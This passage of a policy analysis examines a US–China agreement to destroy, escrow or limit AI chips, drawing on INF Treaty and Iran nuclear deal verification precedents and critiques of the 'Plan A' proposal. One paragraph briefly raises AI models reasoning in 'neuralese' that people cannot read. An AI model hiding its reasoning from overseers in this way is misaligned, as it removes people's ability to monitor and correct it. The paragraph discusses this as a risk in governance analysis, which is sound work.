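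The same is partly true of Huawei. In 2024 the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B and found silicon from TSMC, which embarrassed both companies. A neutral site could produce more discoveries like this. The most sensitive chips are those that companies have mostly kept in their own data centres, such as many of Google's TPUs, because a rival might get its first close look at one at the neutral site.

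To limit what inspectors learn, the agreement could let only the host's laboratory open chips, limit its reports to an agreed set of facts, and require the remains to be melted on site. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, argue for neutral verification bodies and privacy-preserving ways to share data, although their concern is whether manufacturers have built chips honestly. Each rival would have to trust the host not to pass its secrets to the other.

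### How the superpowers destroyed their missiles

The closest precedent for watching a rival destroy its own equipment is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in December 1987. The treaty required them to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, along with launchers and support equipment, within three years of its taking effect, according to the State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* (1987). The total was 2,692 missiles. Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* calls the treaty the first nuclear arms control agreement to reduce nuclear arms.

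The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States destroyed 846, according to *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (1993), the official history of the American On-Site Inspection Agency. The Soviet total included 654 SS-20s, mobile missiles with three warheads each, and 718 shorter-range SS-12s. The two governments could accept unequal numbers because both were eliminating all their missiles of the banned types. This also simplified later checks, because any such missile was a violation after the deadline. A chip exchange that leaves both sides with working chips wouldn't have this advantage.

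The *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Elimination of the Missile Systems* (1987) set out how to destroy each type of equipment. Crews could burn or blow up the rocket stages of ballistic missiles, and then had to burn, crush or blow up whatever was left. They cut cruise missiles in half lengthwise. They also had to cut launcher parts in two at places that weren't assembly joints, so that no one could bolt them back together. A rule for chips could similarly require cutting through the silicon and every memory stack, not just the circuit board.

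Just before each elimination, an inspector from the other country recorded the type and number of items and could ask to look inside the launch canisters. Afterwards, both sides signed a statement of what had been destroyed. A country that lost a missile or destroyed one by accident had to tell the other within 48 hours.

The two countries destroyed their missiles on their own or allied territory, not at a neutral site. The Soviet Union used eight sites at home, and the United States used three at home and one in West Germany. The first Soviet elimination was on 22 July 1988. The first American one was on 8 September, when twelve Soviet inspectors watched the firing of two rocket stages bolted to stands in Texas. Over three years, the On-Site Inspection Agency sent 129 teams to watch Soviet eliminations, an average of one for every 14 missiles. Visiting Soviet teams usually had ten or more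 American escorts, who also arranged their food, housing and transport.

Two rival states could avoid shipping chips abroad by each destroying its own at home with the other's inspectors present. The main advantage of a neutral site is that both sides' chips can be there before either side destroys any. The INF Treaty relied on deadlines instead, and the Soviet Union began destroying its missiles almost seven weeks before the United States did.

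The inspectors also dealt with discrepancies calmly. At an air force base in Arizona, Soviet inspectors found cruise missile canisters that were 20 inches shorter than those in the treaty's official photographs. They worried that the Americans had an undeclared model, but they asked questions instead of accusing anyone of cheating. Chip inspectors could follow this example, since they would probably find many wrong serial numbers and unexpected circuit boards.

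The treaty eventually failed for reasons that had little to do with the eliminations. Watching the destruction of old missiles did not stop Russia from developing a new one of a banned type, and according to Baker the United States took about five years from the start of its development to make a public accusation. The treaty lapsed on 2 August 2019, six months after the United States gave formal notice of withdrawal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019).

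### Why a warhead is harder to confirm than a chip

The INF protocol let each country remove a missile's warhead and guidance system before the missile reached the elimination site. Both countries could therefore keep their most secret and valuable parts, and inspectors never had to confirm that a nuclear warhead was real. A chip agreement that copied this rule would let owners remove and keep the memory, which would defeat much of the agreement's purpose.

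It would be harder for a country to prove that it was dismantling warheads. Inspectors can't test a warhead by setting it off, and they can't open it because its design is a closely guarded secret. They can measure the radiation it gives off, but detailed measurements can reveal how much plutonium or uranium it contains and how the material is arranged. Simpler measurements reveal less, but a fake containing some of the same material might pass.

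From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency tried to solve this with an "information barrier". A detector would take detailed measurements inside a sealed system and show inspectors only a green or red light. But the owner has to trust that the system won't leak secrets, and the inspectors have to trust that a green light is genuine. The three parties developed prototypes but never put the system into use.

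Chip inspectors can avoid most of the problems of inspecting warheads because they can switch the chip on. They can have it multiply random numbers, and each side can check the answer on its own laptop. This test reveals no model weights and little about the chip's design beyond what is on a specification sheet. Missing a fake is also less dangerous. One fake warhead could mean that a country has kept a weapon capable of destroying a city, so inspectors would want to check every warhead. If 1,000 of a million surrendered chips are fakes, the sender has kept 0.1% of what it promised to give up.

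## Escrow instead of destruction

Once both sides' chips have passed their tests, the neutral site's staff could lock them away instead of shredding them. Strictly, escrow means that the owner gives up control of the chips, nobody uses them, and the agreement specifies in advance when they will be returned or destroyed.

In third-party storage, a host country or international body keeps the chips switched off in its own warehouse. Under joint seals, the chips can stay in the owner's country, behind locks, cameras and tamper-evident seals that the rival or an international agency checks. The owner could break the seals but couldn't hide having done so. A looser arrangement leaves the chips running in a place where the rival can disable them. The owner hasn't surrendered these chips, so this is escrow only in the sense that the rival can deprive the owner of something valuable.

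All of these arrangements allow the chips to be destroyed later. According to the notes to a draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, gathering chips in known places would make them easier to destroy if a country kept breaking the rules.

### What the owner gets back

While the agreement lasts, a chip in escrow is as useless to its owner as a destroyed one, and someone has to keep guarding it. Escrow is better for the owner only if the chips are eventually returned, and by then they will have aged.

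If, for illustration, stored chips lose half their value every two years, a country's 500,000 new chips, priced at the H100's launch price of $34,000 each, would be worth $17 billion when stored and $17 × (½)^(t/2) billion after t years.

| Years in storage | Worth of the chips | Share of the original worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $17 billion | 100% |
| 1 | $12 billion | 71% |
| 2 | $8.5 billion | 50% |
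| 4 | $4.3 billion | 25% |
| 6 | $2.1 billion | 13% |
| 10 | $0.5 billion | 3% |

The right to get chips back is therefore valuable mainly if the deal fails early. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives one Plan A author's estimate of about 50% for the chance that an international slowdown breaks down or seriously degrades within ten years. If every such failure returns the chips to their owners, and the risk is the same each year, the deal has a half-life of ten years. A chip's value halves every two years, so owners recover on average 2/(2 + 10), or one sixth, of what their chips were worth when they entered escrow. For $17 billion of chips, that is about $2.8 billion.

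The assumption that stored chips lose their value could easily be wrong. Old chips lose value mostly because factories keep making better ones, so if the agreement also stopped production, the price of stored chips might hold or even rise. Price is also a poor measure of danger. After six years in storage, 500,000 H100s that still work can perform as many operations per second as when they went in, so a rival has nearly as much to fear from their return even if they have lost most of their market value.

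### Does a return rule make the agreement more stable?

A government that can get its chips back risks less by joining. This matters most to the side that makes fewer chips. In the earlier example, side A added 3.1 million H100-equivalents a year and side B only 100,000. If each side destroyed 500,000 and the agreement then collapsed, A would replace its loss in about two months, but B would need five years. If the chips had instead been held in escrow and all returned within three months, both sides would be back where they started at about the same time.

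B therefore has a much better reason than A to ask for escrow, and A has a good reason to refuse. Escrow cuts the time B needs to recover those chips from five years to three months, and does nothing for A. It also makes leaving easier for whichever government first wants to leave the deal.

How serious this is depends on the return rule. If the store gave chips back to whichever side asked, each side would want to ask first. Returning both sides' chips on the same schedule, whoever left and for whatever reason, would be safer because quitting would bring no head start. The agreement could also require six months' notice, as the INF Treaty did, and then release a tenth of the chips each month. The full return would take about sixteen months from notice, which would restore some of the breakout time lost by storing chips instead of destroying them.

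Negotiators might prefer to return only the innocent side's chips and destroy the cheater's. This would deter cheating better, but somebody would have to decide who cheated, and the accused government would dispute the verdict. Returning both sides' chips regardless of fault rewards the cheater, but it works even if the governments no longer agree on anything.

Escrow probably makes an agreement easier to start and somewhat easier to end. That tradeoff seems good for small early rounds, when neither side trusts the other and few chips are at stake, but it is bad for deep cuts, whose main purpose is to slow breakout. An agreement could combine escrow and destruction by storing each batch for four years and then shredding it. On the assumption above, the owner would by then be giving up only a quarter of the chips' original value.

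### Iran's sealed centrifuges

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran used both seals and shipment abroad. It limited Iran's centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium by raising its share of the isotope used in reactor fuel and, at much higher concentrations, in bombs. Its text, the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015), let Iran keep 5,060 of its basic centrifuges installed at Natanz and 1,044 at Fordow. Iran had nearly 20,000 centrifuges before the deal, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm.

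Iran put the rest of its centrifuges into storage under continuous monitoring by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation counts more than 13,000 of them, which fits the figures for the two sites. Natanz went from over 16,000 centrifuges to 5,060, according to the Arms Control Association's *The P5+1 and Iran Nuclear Deal Alert, January 21*. About 2,000 more came from Fordow, according to Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline*.

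In the first weeks, crews removed 4,112 basic centrifuges from one hall at a rate of about 147 a day, as World Nuclear News' *Iran removes centrifuges from enrichment plants* reported. They stored them in Hall B of the same plant at Natanz, so the centrifuges stayed in Iran's own building under international monitoring.

Iran also had to strip out pipework, cabling and vacuum pumps, which would slow any attempt to restart. Chip inspectors could copy this by storing network cables and cooling equipment separately from the chips. Iran could replace a broken centrifuge with a stored one of the basic type once the IAEA had confirmed the failure. A chip store could supply spares in the same way, so owners could keep their remaining data centres running without buying new chips.

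The monitoring worked while the agreement lasted. Six weeks after the limits took effect, the IAEA's *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016) reported that every stored centrifuge was still in storage. A year later, *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano on Iran* (2017) confirmed that Iran had finished clearing Fordow on time. The IAEA expected its monitoring in Iran to cost €9.2 million a year, including wider inspections unrelated to the stored centrifuges. Even at that price, guarding $17 billion of chips would cost less than 0.1% of their original value each year.

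The rule for Iran's uranium was stricter. Iran could keep no more than 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium and had to dilute the rest or sell it abroad in return for natural uranium. In December 2015 a ship took about 11 tonnes to Russia. Iran got rid of 98% of its stockpile, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

The United States left the agreement in May 2018, although inspectors were still reporting that Iran was within its limits. Iran began to exceed them about a year later. In November 2019 it resumed enriching uranium at Fordow with centrifuges that the agreement had left there, and it also reinstalled advanced centrifuges from storage. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, compared with the agreed maximum of 3.67%. In 2022 it removed many of the IAEA's cameras, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Natanz and Fordow.

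Seals in the owner's country can thus alert a rival, but they can't stop the owner from breaking them. Iran couldn't get back the uranium stored in Russia, so it had to enrich a new stockpile. A government that mainly feared a quick breakout would therefore want the other side's chips stored abroad. The case is also uncomfortable for supporters of escrow because the first country to leave had put nothing into storage, though in a chip exchange both sides would have something to lose.

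### Who could hold the chips?

Chips in escrow would be easy to steal. Half a million H100s on plug-in cards would fit into 30 lorries, so soldiers who captured the warehouse could empty it quickly. The guards would need a way to make the chips unusable within minutes.

A country allied with neither side may still be an unreliable host for the chips, because the United States and China can put pressure on almost any country through trade, loans or military threats, and the host might also want the chips for itself. A host's neutrality matters less than the harm it could do if it gave in to pressure. If the vault opens only when the owner, the rival and the host all use their keys, a host that sides with one rival can't unlock the chips for it. The host could still deliberately allow a robbery, so each rival should keep inspectors at the site with the means to destroy the other's chips.

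An international body could own the stored chips even if they were kept on a country's soil. The IAEA has done this since 2019 with a reserve of reactor fuel material in Kazakhstan. But nobody has tested that arrangement by trying to seize the reserve, which would be much less useful to a great power than half a million AI chips.

Two hosts could also hold the chips instead of one, with each country's chips kept close to its rival. The owner would then find it very difficult to take them back by force. Neither host would be neutral, but each side would have the same leverage over the other.

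### Plan A: working chips within the rival's reach

Plan A takes this idea furthest. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, presents it as "a recommendation, not a prediction". The project expects such agreements to be fragile, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* cites the Iran deal, which "barely made it two years", as a precedent. The plan is therefore meant to settle in advance what happens to the chips when the deal ends.

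After the deal begins, the United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China builds its own in Canada, next to the United States. The chips keep working and both economies benefit. If the deal collapses, each country can destroy the other's new data centres, so that a renewed race doesn't start with far more computing power than the old one. Kokotajlo calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

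Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he would combine two methods of escrow. First, manufacturers could design the new chips to stop working unless they kept receiving a code from the rival country. Governments might suspect that this system had been hacked, so the plan also relies on the chips' location, which is much harder to fake. If Chinese troops moved in on an American data centre in Mongolia, the staff would wreck the chips before leaving. China would gain no chips, and no one would need to fire missiles at data centres outside Washington.

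*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* argues that placing the data centres farther from the rival would be more dangerous, because the owner might then fight to keep them and succeed. The rival might also decide that destroying them was too much trouble, which would leave all the new chips available for a race.

Plan A also includes some strict escrow. Each country has chips in "cold storage" that survive a collapse, in proportion to the balance of power before the deal. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique by Tom Davidson, puts the shares at 80% for the United States, 8% for China and 12% for everyone else. By 2040 the United States would have 35% of the world's computing power and China 20%. If they destroyed each other's data centres and fell back on cold storage, the American advantage over China would rise from less than 2:1 to 10:1.

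This return rule restores the old balance, as both sides agreed, but it also gives China a strong reason never to carry out its threat. An American government that cared mostly about its lead over China might be glad if the deal collapsed.

Canada and Mongolia would also have to agree. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the plan treats them as convenient locations when they are sovereign countries that would bargain hard. Kokotajlo replies that other countries could take their place. He thinks several would volunteer, since a host could get money, visibility into the data centres and perhaps a share in them. The host would also be able to destroy the data centres, which he considers a large concession. That concession makes it more likely that some country would agree, but it adds another government whose intentions both rivals have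 to worry about.

More AI powers would complicate the plan further. Davidson expects that if Europe caught up, some of its data centres would have to be within America's reach and some within China's. The United States could then stop a dangerous European project only with China's help.

### Would either side carry out the threat?

Nuclear deterrence works because a country that attacks expects the victim to strike back. Davidson points out that in Plan A the same fear of retaliation protects a country that cheats. If the United States secretly starts a race to superintelligence, China can destroy the American data centres, but it would have to expect to lose its own, so it may tolerate the cheating. To stop the United States from quickly rebuilding, China would also have to destroy American chip factories and robots, and the United States could do the same to China. Davidson thinks that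 by then this would mean destroying most of the physical economy.

Kokotajlo agrees that the cost would be huge, and he wants it to be. He told 80,000 Hours that governments should be able to stop something that terrifies them, but shouldn't destroy each other's chips over a tariff. They can use ordinary diplomacy for projects that worry them less. He concedes that one country might go ahead anyway, betting that the others won't sacrifice chips to stop it. Even then, he argues, the world would have had several more years to prepare, and the others would have held back only because they thought the danger was fairly small. But they could be wrong about that, and Kokotajlo says his greatest worry is regulators approving something dangerous.

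Governments would also find it hard to tell when they were under threat. Radar can detect a missile launch, but *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical review, compares a warning about AI to a panel of quarrelsome experts deciding whether the missiles might be in the air. A government could destroy an enormous investment by mistake, or it could pretend to be alarmed. If China's economy came to depend less on AI chips than America's, for example, China might gain from wrecking both countries' chips. Plan A would publish records of research in the data centres as it happened, so that rival companies and governments could all check it for signs of danger, but they could still disagree about what was dangerous.

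Plan A has no procedure for settling such a disagreement. In its example, set in 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI models that keep learning while they work. American regulators want this banned, but Chinese regulators don't. The American president and Xi Jinping bargain and threaten each other until Xi accepts a ban that applies to both countries. The reviewer asks whether the plan is to have regular confrontations like the Cuban Missile Crisis.

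Kokotajlo replied that his team had debated how many rules to propose and would welcome better ones. He still thought that a deal providing openness and mutual vulnerability, and leaving everything else to negotiation, would be much better than no deal. The reviewer answered that the lack of rules would stop governments from signing, because they would be putting their economies at a rival's mercy. This objection is strong, since even the Iran agreement, which put much less at risk, had a Joint Commission and a procedure for disputes.

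Friedman's main fear is that vulnerable data centres would invite pre-emptive strikes, seizure and sabotage. Nuclear powers keep some missiles out of reach of a surprise attack, but nobody can hide a giant data centre in Mongolia. But a surprise attack on the data centres would achieve less than this comparison suggests, because the victim could still retaliate. If China seized the American data centres, the United States could still withhold the codes from China's chips and send troops into Canada. Striking first makes sense mainly for a country that has secretly disabled the codes on its own chips and is ready to defend them. Davidson warns about both preparations and suggests barring each country's military from the whole area around its data centres.

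The codes could also make a false alarm less damaging. A government that wasn't sure of a violation could withhold them for a day, which would stop the chips without destroying them. This threat is more believable because it is easier to carry out, but for the same reason governments would be tempted to abuse it in a trade dispute.

Storing idle chips largely avoids this problem. No hospital or company depends on them, so a government could order their destruction without causing an immediate economic crisis, which would make the threat easier to believe. Storage could also begin with existing chips, while Plan A's codes require new ones.

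## How long a cut lasts and how much it slows AI

Unless an agreement also limits production, how long a cut lasts depends mostly on how fast factories make new chips.

### How quickly factories replace chips

The table uses quarterly estimates from Epoch AI's *AI chip production*. The last two columns assume that each company keeps up its July to September 2025 pace.

| Chip designer | Output, January to September 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Output per year at the later pace | Time to make 500,000 |
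|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 6.0 million | 9.5 million | 19 days |
| Google | 1.9 million | 3.2 million | 2 months |
| Huawei | 0.4 million | 0.5 million | 11 months |

Nvidia could therefore replace 500,000 H100-equivalents in less than three weeks. That would take only about 200,000 of its newer B200 chips, each of which counts as roughly 2.5 H100s. In the earlier examples, side B added only 100,000 H100-equivalents a year and needed five years to replace 500,000. Huawei made about five times side B's yearly number in 2025, so China could replace lost chips faster than side B if Huawei can keep getting enough memory.

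Huawei's output is also growing. It plans to launch one new AI chip in the first quarter of 2027 and another in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the version for training is coming three quarters earlier than planned, but that Huawei admits it can't make enough chips to meet demand. For now, any chip Huawei made to replace a surrendered one would leave another customer waiting.

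### What happens to a halved stockpile

The world's AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months, with a 90% range of six to eight. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the total tripled in 2025, which implies a doubling time of seven and a half months. Newly installed compute grew slightly more slowly, and another Epoch AI estimate puts the doubling time of sales at nine months. Eight months is a reasonable round figure for the doubling time.

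If a stockpile doubles every T months, it was half its present size T months ago. Destroying half of it therefore sets it back by T months. More generally, destroying a fraction q sets it back by

T × log₂(1 / (1 − q)).

The stockpile recovers faster than this suggests, because the factories don't shrink along with it. They are making about twice as many chips as they were T months ago. If the stockpile was S before the cut, then t months later it is

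S × 2^(t/T) − qS,

and it returns to its old size after T × log₂(1 + q) months. The table shows both results for a doubling time of eight months.

| Cut | Sets the stockpile back by | Time to regain its old size |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 months | 1.1 months |
| 50% | 8 months | 4.7 months |
| 90% | 27 months | 7.4 months |
| 99% | 53 months | 7.9 months |

Even if the whole world destroyed every AI chip, factories would make as many again in eight months, as long as their output kept growing at the same rate. Two years after a 50% cut, the world's compute would be only about three weeks behind where it would have been without the cut.

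These are world averages, and the two rivals would recover at different speeds. Suppose the United States gave up 6 million of its 12 million H100-equivalents and China gave up 1 million of its 2 million. If the United States kept getting 72% of new compute, it could replace its loss in six or seven months at the pace of late 2025. Huawei would need nearly two years to replace China's loss, although imports, smuggling and growth in Huawei's output would shorten China's recovery. China therefore has the stronger reason to insist on a production limit.

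The two countries could instead repeat the exchange. But to hold the world's stockpile at half its old size, they would have to arrange for every new chip to be destroyed. In the first eight months that would be about 17 million H100-equivalents, costing some $250 billion at the B200's price of $37,000. Nobody would buy chips on those terms, so the factories would soon stop making them. The countries would then have a production limit, but would have wasted a lot of money getting there.

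### Watching the factories

A production limit is probably the easiest part of the agreement to check outside China. The notes to the draft treaty on If Anyone Builds It say that most AI chips come from versions of a single TSMC manufacturing process, which probably only two or three plants can run. They suggest tracking ASML's most advanced machines and following the chips through every stage of production, from memory and the main silicon to packaging, testing and server assembly.

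Inspectors at several stages of chip production could check each other's numbers. Epoch AI already estimates how much silicon, packaging and memory the known AI chips use, and compares this with how much the suppliers make. Inspectors could do this much more accurately with the suppliers' records. For example, if memory makers shipped a plant 5 million stacks, enough for 1 million H100s, and the plant reported only 900,000 finished chips, it would have to account for the other 500,000 stacks. Some would be in storage or defective, and inspectors could ask to see them.

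Astral Codex Ten says the supply of new chips would be easy to control, because the United States and China could tell the few companies involved to sell only to licensed customers and then send auditors. Inspectors would have to distinguish AI chips from the phone chips made at the same plants, but the two look quite different. China would be harder to inspect because Huawei's main manufacturer, SMIC, doesn't have ASML's most advanced machines and relies on older, more common ones. American inspectors would have to look for undeclared plants as well as visit the known ones.

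Chipmaking equipment matters more than chips in the long run, because an AI chip is typically useful for only a few years while a factory can keep producing for many. The treaty notes therefore propose stricter limits on selling the equipment than on selling chips. Without those limits, a country could join the agreement, build up its factories, and then leave. If monitoring proved impossible, governments could ban new AI chips altogether. Inspectors would still have to visit the factories, but only to confirm that they had closed or were making something else.

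A ban on new chips would also shrink the stockpile without any exchange, as chips wear out. Epoch AI thinks an AI chip typically lasts three to six years. The decline might be slow, because owners would probably look after their chips better if they couldn't buy new ones. An exchange would remove chips at once, which matters if governments think the danger is only a year or two away.

### How much would fewer chips slow AI?

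According to Forethought, the AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute would make a software-driven intelligence explosion about five times faster. In this hypothetical process, AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, and progress speeds up without new chips.

The relation makes speed proportional to compute raised to the power of 0.7. If it also holds when compute is cut, a 50% cut would slow the explosion about 1.6-fold, a 90% cut 5-fold and a 99% cut 25-fold. An explosion that would have taken one year would then take about 20 months, 5 years or 25 years, respectively.

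Nobody has observed an intelligence explosion, so the estimate presumably comes from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, which the project sets out in a supplement to Plan A. A commenter on Forethought's critique disputes the very large speed-ups that follow from it, arguing that research needs more than compute and that some steps take a fixed amount of time. For example, more chips won't shorten a week-long wait to see whether an attempt worked.

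This objection is much stronger against adding chips than against removing them. Suppose a one-year explosion consists of six months of waiting and six months of computation, and that computation time is inversely proportional to the number of chips. With ten times the chips, the explosion would still take more than six months. With a tenth of the chips, the computation would take five years and the whole explosion five and a half. Someone who doubts that more compute would speed AI up much can therefore still believe that a deep cut would slow it down a great deal.

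A bigger problem is that the estimate is about the compute available for research, and owners can give up other work first. After a 90% cut, a company that had used half its chips to serve customers could put all its remaining chips into research. Its research compute would fall to a fifth of the old level instead of a tenth, and by the same relation the slowdown would be threefold instead of fivefold.

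### Chips that pile up during a pause

Plan A would pause most software progress from about 2030 but let countries keep building data centres. Davidson, in a critique for Forethought, compares the growing stock of chips to dry tinder. Under the plan, the world's compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Suppose each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion five times faster. If the deal collapsed in 2033, an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would be 25 times faster and could take two weeks. If it collapsed in 2040, the explosion would be about 600 times faster and could be over within a day.

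Better methods would also accumulate. Companies in Plan A have to publish their research, and regulators then decide which methods are too dangerous to use. Anyone who broke the deal could immediately use all the banned ones. More companies and countries would also have enough chips to try to build superintelligence, and each would have to worry that another might secretly succeed within a week. That fear could push one of them to try first.

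Davidson doesn't think this is always a decisive objection. If an ordinary race to superintelligence were 99% likely to kill everyone, a faster race could hardly be worse. But if the risk were 10%, and a shortage of compute would have prevented an intelligence explosion altogether, building up the chips could create a danger that wouldn't otherwise have existed.

Davidson's alternative is to ban new chips and chip factories and let software improve slowly. This has a serious drawback, because he thinks it is probably safer to make AI more capable with more compute than with cleverer software. Developers with plenty of compute could run very large models that reason in readable text, whereas those with less might turn sooner to "neuralese", in which a model reasons in strings of numbers that people can't read. Better software is also easier to steal and use in a secret project. Davidson isn't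 sure which approach is safer, but he leans towards starting with software, because governments could add chips later but would find it very hard to get rid of thousands of valuable data centres once companies had built them.

An exchange of chips goes further in the direction Davidson favours, since it removes existing chips. If the world cut its compute by 90% in 2030 and held it there until 2033, it would then have a thousandth of the compute it would have under Plan A. The AI Futures Project estimates that an intelligence explosion in 2033 would be 125 times slower than under Plan A. It would take about five years instead of two weeks, at least until chip factories started up again. That would give governments time to notice and negotiate a new deal.

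Davidson's point about valuable data centres also applies to the exchange. A deep cut becomes harder each year that governments wait to begin, because there are more chips and more companies that depend on them.

Plan A's main answer to the tinder problem is for rival states to threaten to destroy each other's data centres. According to Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, it rejects a complete shutdown of AI development because the agreement would probably be unstable and hard to sell. If Plan A is right that every such agreement eventually fails, the number of chips left at that point matters a lot, which is an argument for removing some.

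### Restricting the supply of compute

One person who worked on Plan A for months would prefer a version that lets research on algorithms continue but slows it substantially by heavily restricting the supply of compute. He thinks this alone would gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios, though he gives no calculation. His proposal doesn't require anyone to destroy existing chips, but an exchange would complement it. The supply restrictions would keep surrendered chips from being replaced, and the exchange would avoid the years of waiting for old chips to wear out.

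Another participant in the discussion of Plan A asked why governments willing to sign such a deal couldn't go much further and destroy a large part of the existing chips, the factories, the most advanced chipmaking machines and the equipment for building those machines. He trusts governments to control physical objects more than to regulate research, where officials would have to judge whether each new technique was dangerous.

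A defender of Plan A replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that secret projects would matter more. 100,000 hidden chips would give a country little advantage in a world full of data centres, but they might be among the most powerful computers left if the world had dismantled its chip industry. The secret project could keep improving its algorithms for ten years while everyone else made no progress, and by 2040 it might be close to automating AI research.

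The advocate of dismantling replied that the hidden chips would probably break after about five years and that the project couldn't buy replacements. The advocate also argued that spies would more likely than not discover the project, and that even if it built a very capable AI, it would still need factories, robots and weapons to gain much power. These would be easy to see in a world that had few of them. These points are reasonable, but the last depends on how much a superintelligence could achieve with only a few machines, which nobody knows.

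### When fewer chips can do more

Better algorithms are the main reason to doubt that a cut would last, even with a perfect production limit. If they reduce the compute needed for the same result by a factor of a each year, the remaining chips can do what the whole stockpile once did after

log(1 / (1 − q)) / log(a)

years. The table shows how long this takes at the two ends of Barnett's range of estimates.

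| Cut | Threefold reduction a year | Sixtyfold reduction a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 months | 2 months |
| 90% | 2 years 1 month | 7 months |
| 99% | 4 years 2 months | 1 year 1 month |

A 50% cut would therefore delay AI progress by less than a year, even on the slowest estimate. It would still have some effect after that, because without it there would be twice as many chips, which could do twice as much with the new algorithms. But to keep everyone below a fixed level of capability, governments would need another cut after roughly the time shown in the table.

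The usual reply is that algorithms improve partly because researchers have so much compute. They need chips to test their ideas, and some improvements save a lot of compute only in very large training runs. One participant in the discussion of Plan A estimates that about 90% of progress depends on scale. If that's right, a country that lost most of its chips would also find better algorithms more slowly, and the times in the table are too short. A commenter on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* adds that there seem to have been few sudden leaps that work with far less compute than the leading projects use.

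The estimate of 15 to 30 years depends heavily on this reply. If the compute needed kept falling threefold a year for 15 years, one chip could do work that takes 14 million today. No partial cut in chips could make up for that. Restricting compute could delay AI by decades only if it also slowed research on algorithms to a small fraction of its present speed.

Other participants expect the next big advance to come from researchers experimenting with small models. Once the researchers published it, thousands of groups might be able to build a dangerous AI on modest hardware, and an exchange of chips would be almost useless. These participants would therefore restrict the publication of research as well. The record of past advances is evidence against their expectation, but not very strong evidence, because one exception would be enough to undermine the exchange.

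### Breakout time

Governments also care about breakout time, which is how long a state that leaves the agreement would need to reach the forbidden capability, because other states would have only that long to react. Destroying chips lengthens breakout time, though the treaty notes on If Anyone Builds It, the website for a book by two leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, add the condition "absent algorithmic advancements". A state without chips would first have to learn to make them, which is slow and hard to hide.

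How long a cut delays a project depends heavily on the factories and the algorithms. Suppose a forbidden project needs 1 million H100-equivalents for six months, and China has 2 million. It could start at once and finish in six months. After a 90% cut, it would have 200,000, and the project would take 30 months if China couldn't make any more. If its factories were intact and quickly returned to Huawei's 2025 output of about 44,000 H100-equivalents a month, the project would take about 13 months.

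If algorithms had improved threefold while the agreement was in force, the project would need only a third of the computation. It would then take 10 months without factories, or six months with them, the same as before the cut.

The institute doesn't require destruction mainly because it is confident in monitoring, but it acknowledges in the notes that monitoring becomes harder as AI improves. Inspectors can detect the training of a new model much more easily than dangerous research by an existing one. In August 2025 the institute thought that existing models weren't obviously good enough at such research for this to matter much. It warned that verification could become more expensive or even impossible if governments waited too long. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the case for keeping the chips is weaker than it was when the treaty came out.

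## Why the United States and China might accept or refuse

Each government will compare an exchange with what it can get on its own, so neither will join just because inspectors could verify the deal. The United States can already limit China's stockpile through export controls, without giving up any of its own chips. China can keep building its own chips and hope to catch up.

### What the United States would give up

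American officials say they want to stay ahead in AI. In May 2026 Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary and the main American voice in AI talks with China, called keeping the lead "of utmost importance", according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said it would be "dumb" to sell America's best technology to a country that could copy it and leap ahead. President Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails on AI because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

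A proportional cut would leave the ratio of American to Chinese chips unchanged, but the United States would give up about seven chips for every one China did. Opponents could easily call that disarmament, and a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, objected even to selling China the H200, an older Nvidia chip, because he thought the sales threatened the American lead. Trump would therefore face resistance from both parties.

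One-for-one terms would be easier to defend in Washington because they raise the ratio of American to Chinese compute. But a government that cares mainly about its lead can raise that ratio with export controls, without giving up its own chips. An exchange offers it more than export controls do only if it also fears what American companies might build, since export controls don't slow those companies down.

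### What China would give up

The AI Futures Project's Plan A predicts that China will want a deal more than the United States does. In its scenario, the United States has a large and growing lead in both models and compute by 2029. Being second becomes more frightening as AI gets more powerful, so the country that is falling behind has more to gain from stopping the race.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that China probably won't see itself this way. The review puts the American lead in models at about eight months and leaves open whether it will grow. China is already ahead in electricity, batteries, industrial robots and much else. Even if an eight-month lead in AI would let America dominate everything, China's leaders might not believe it in time. Kokotajlo concedes that this would seriously weaken his argument, but replies that if China did catch up, the United States would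 have more reason to want a deal.

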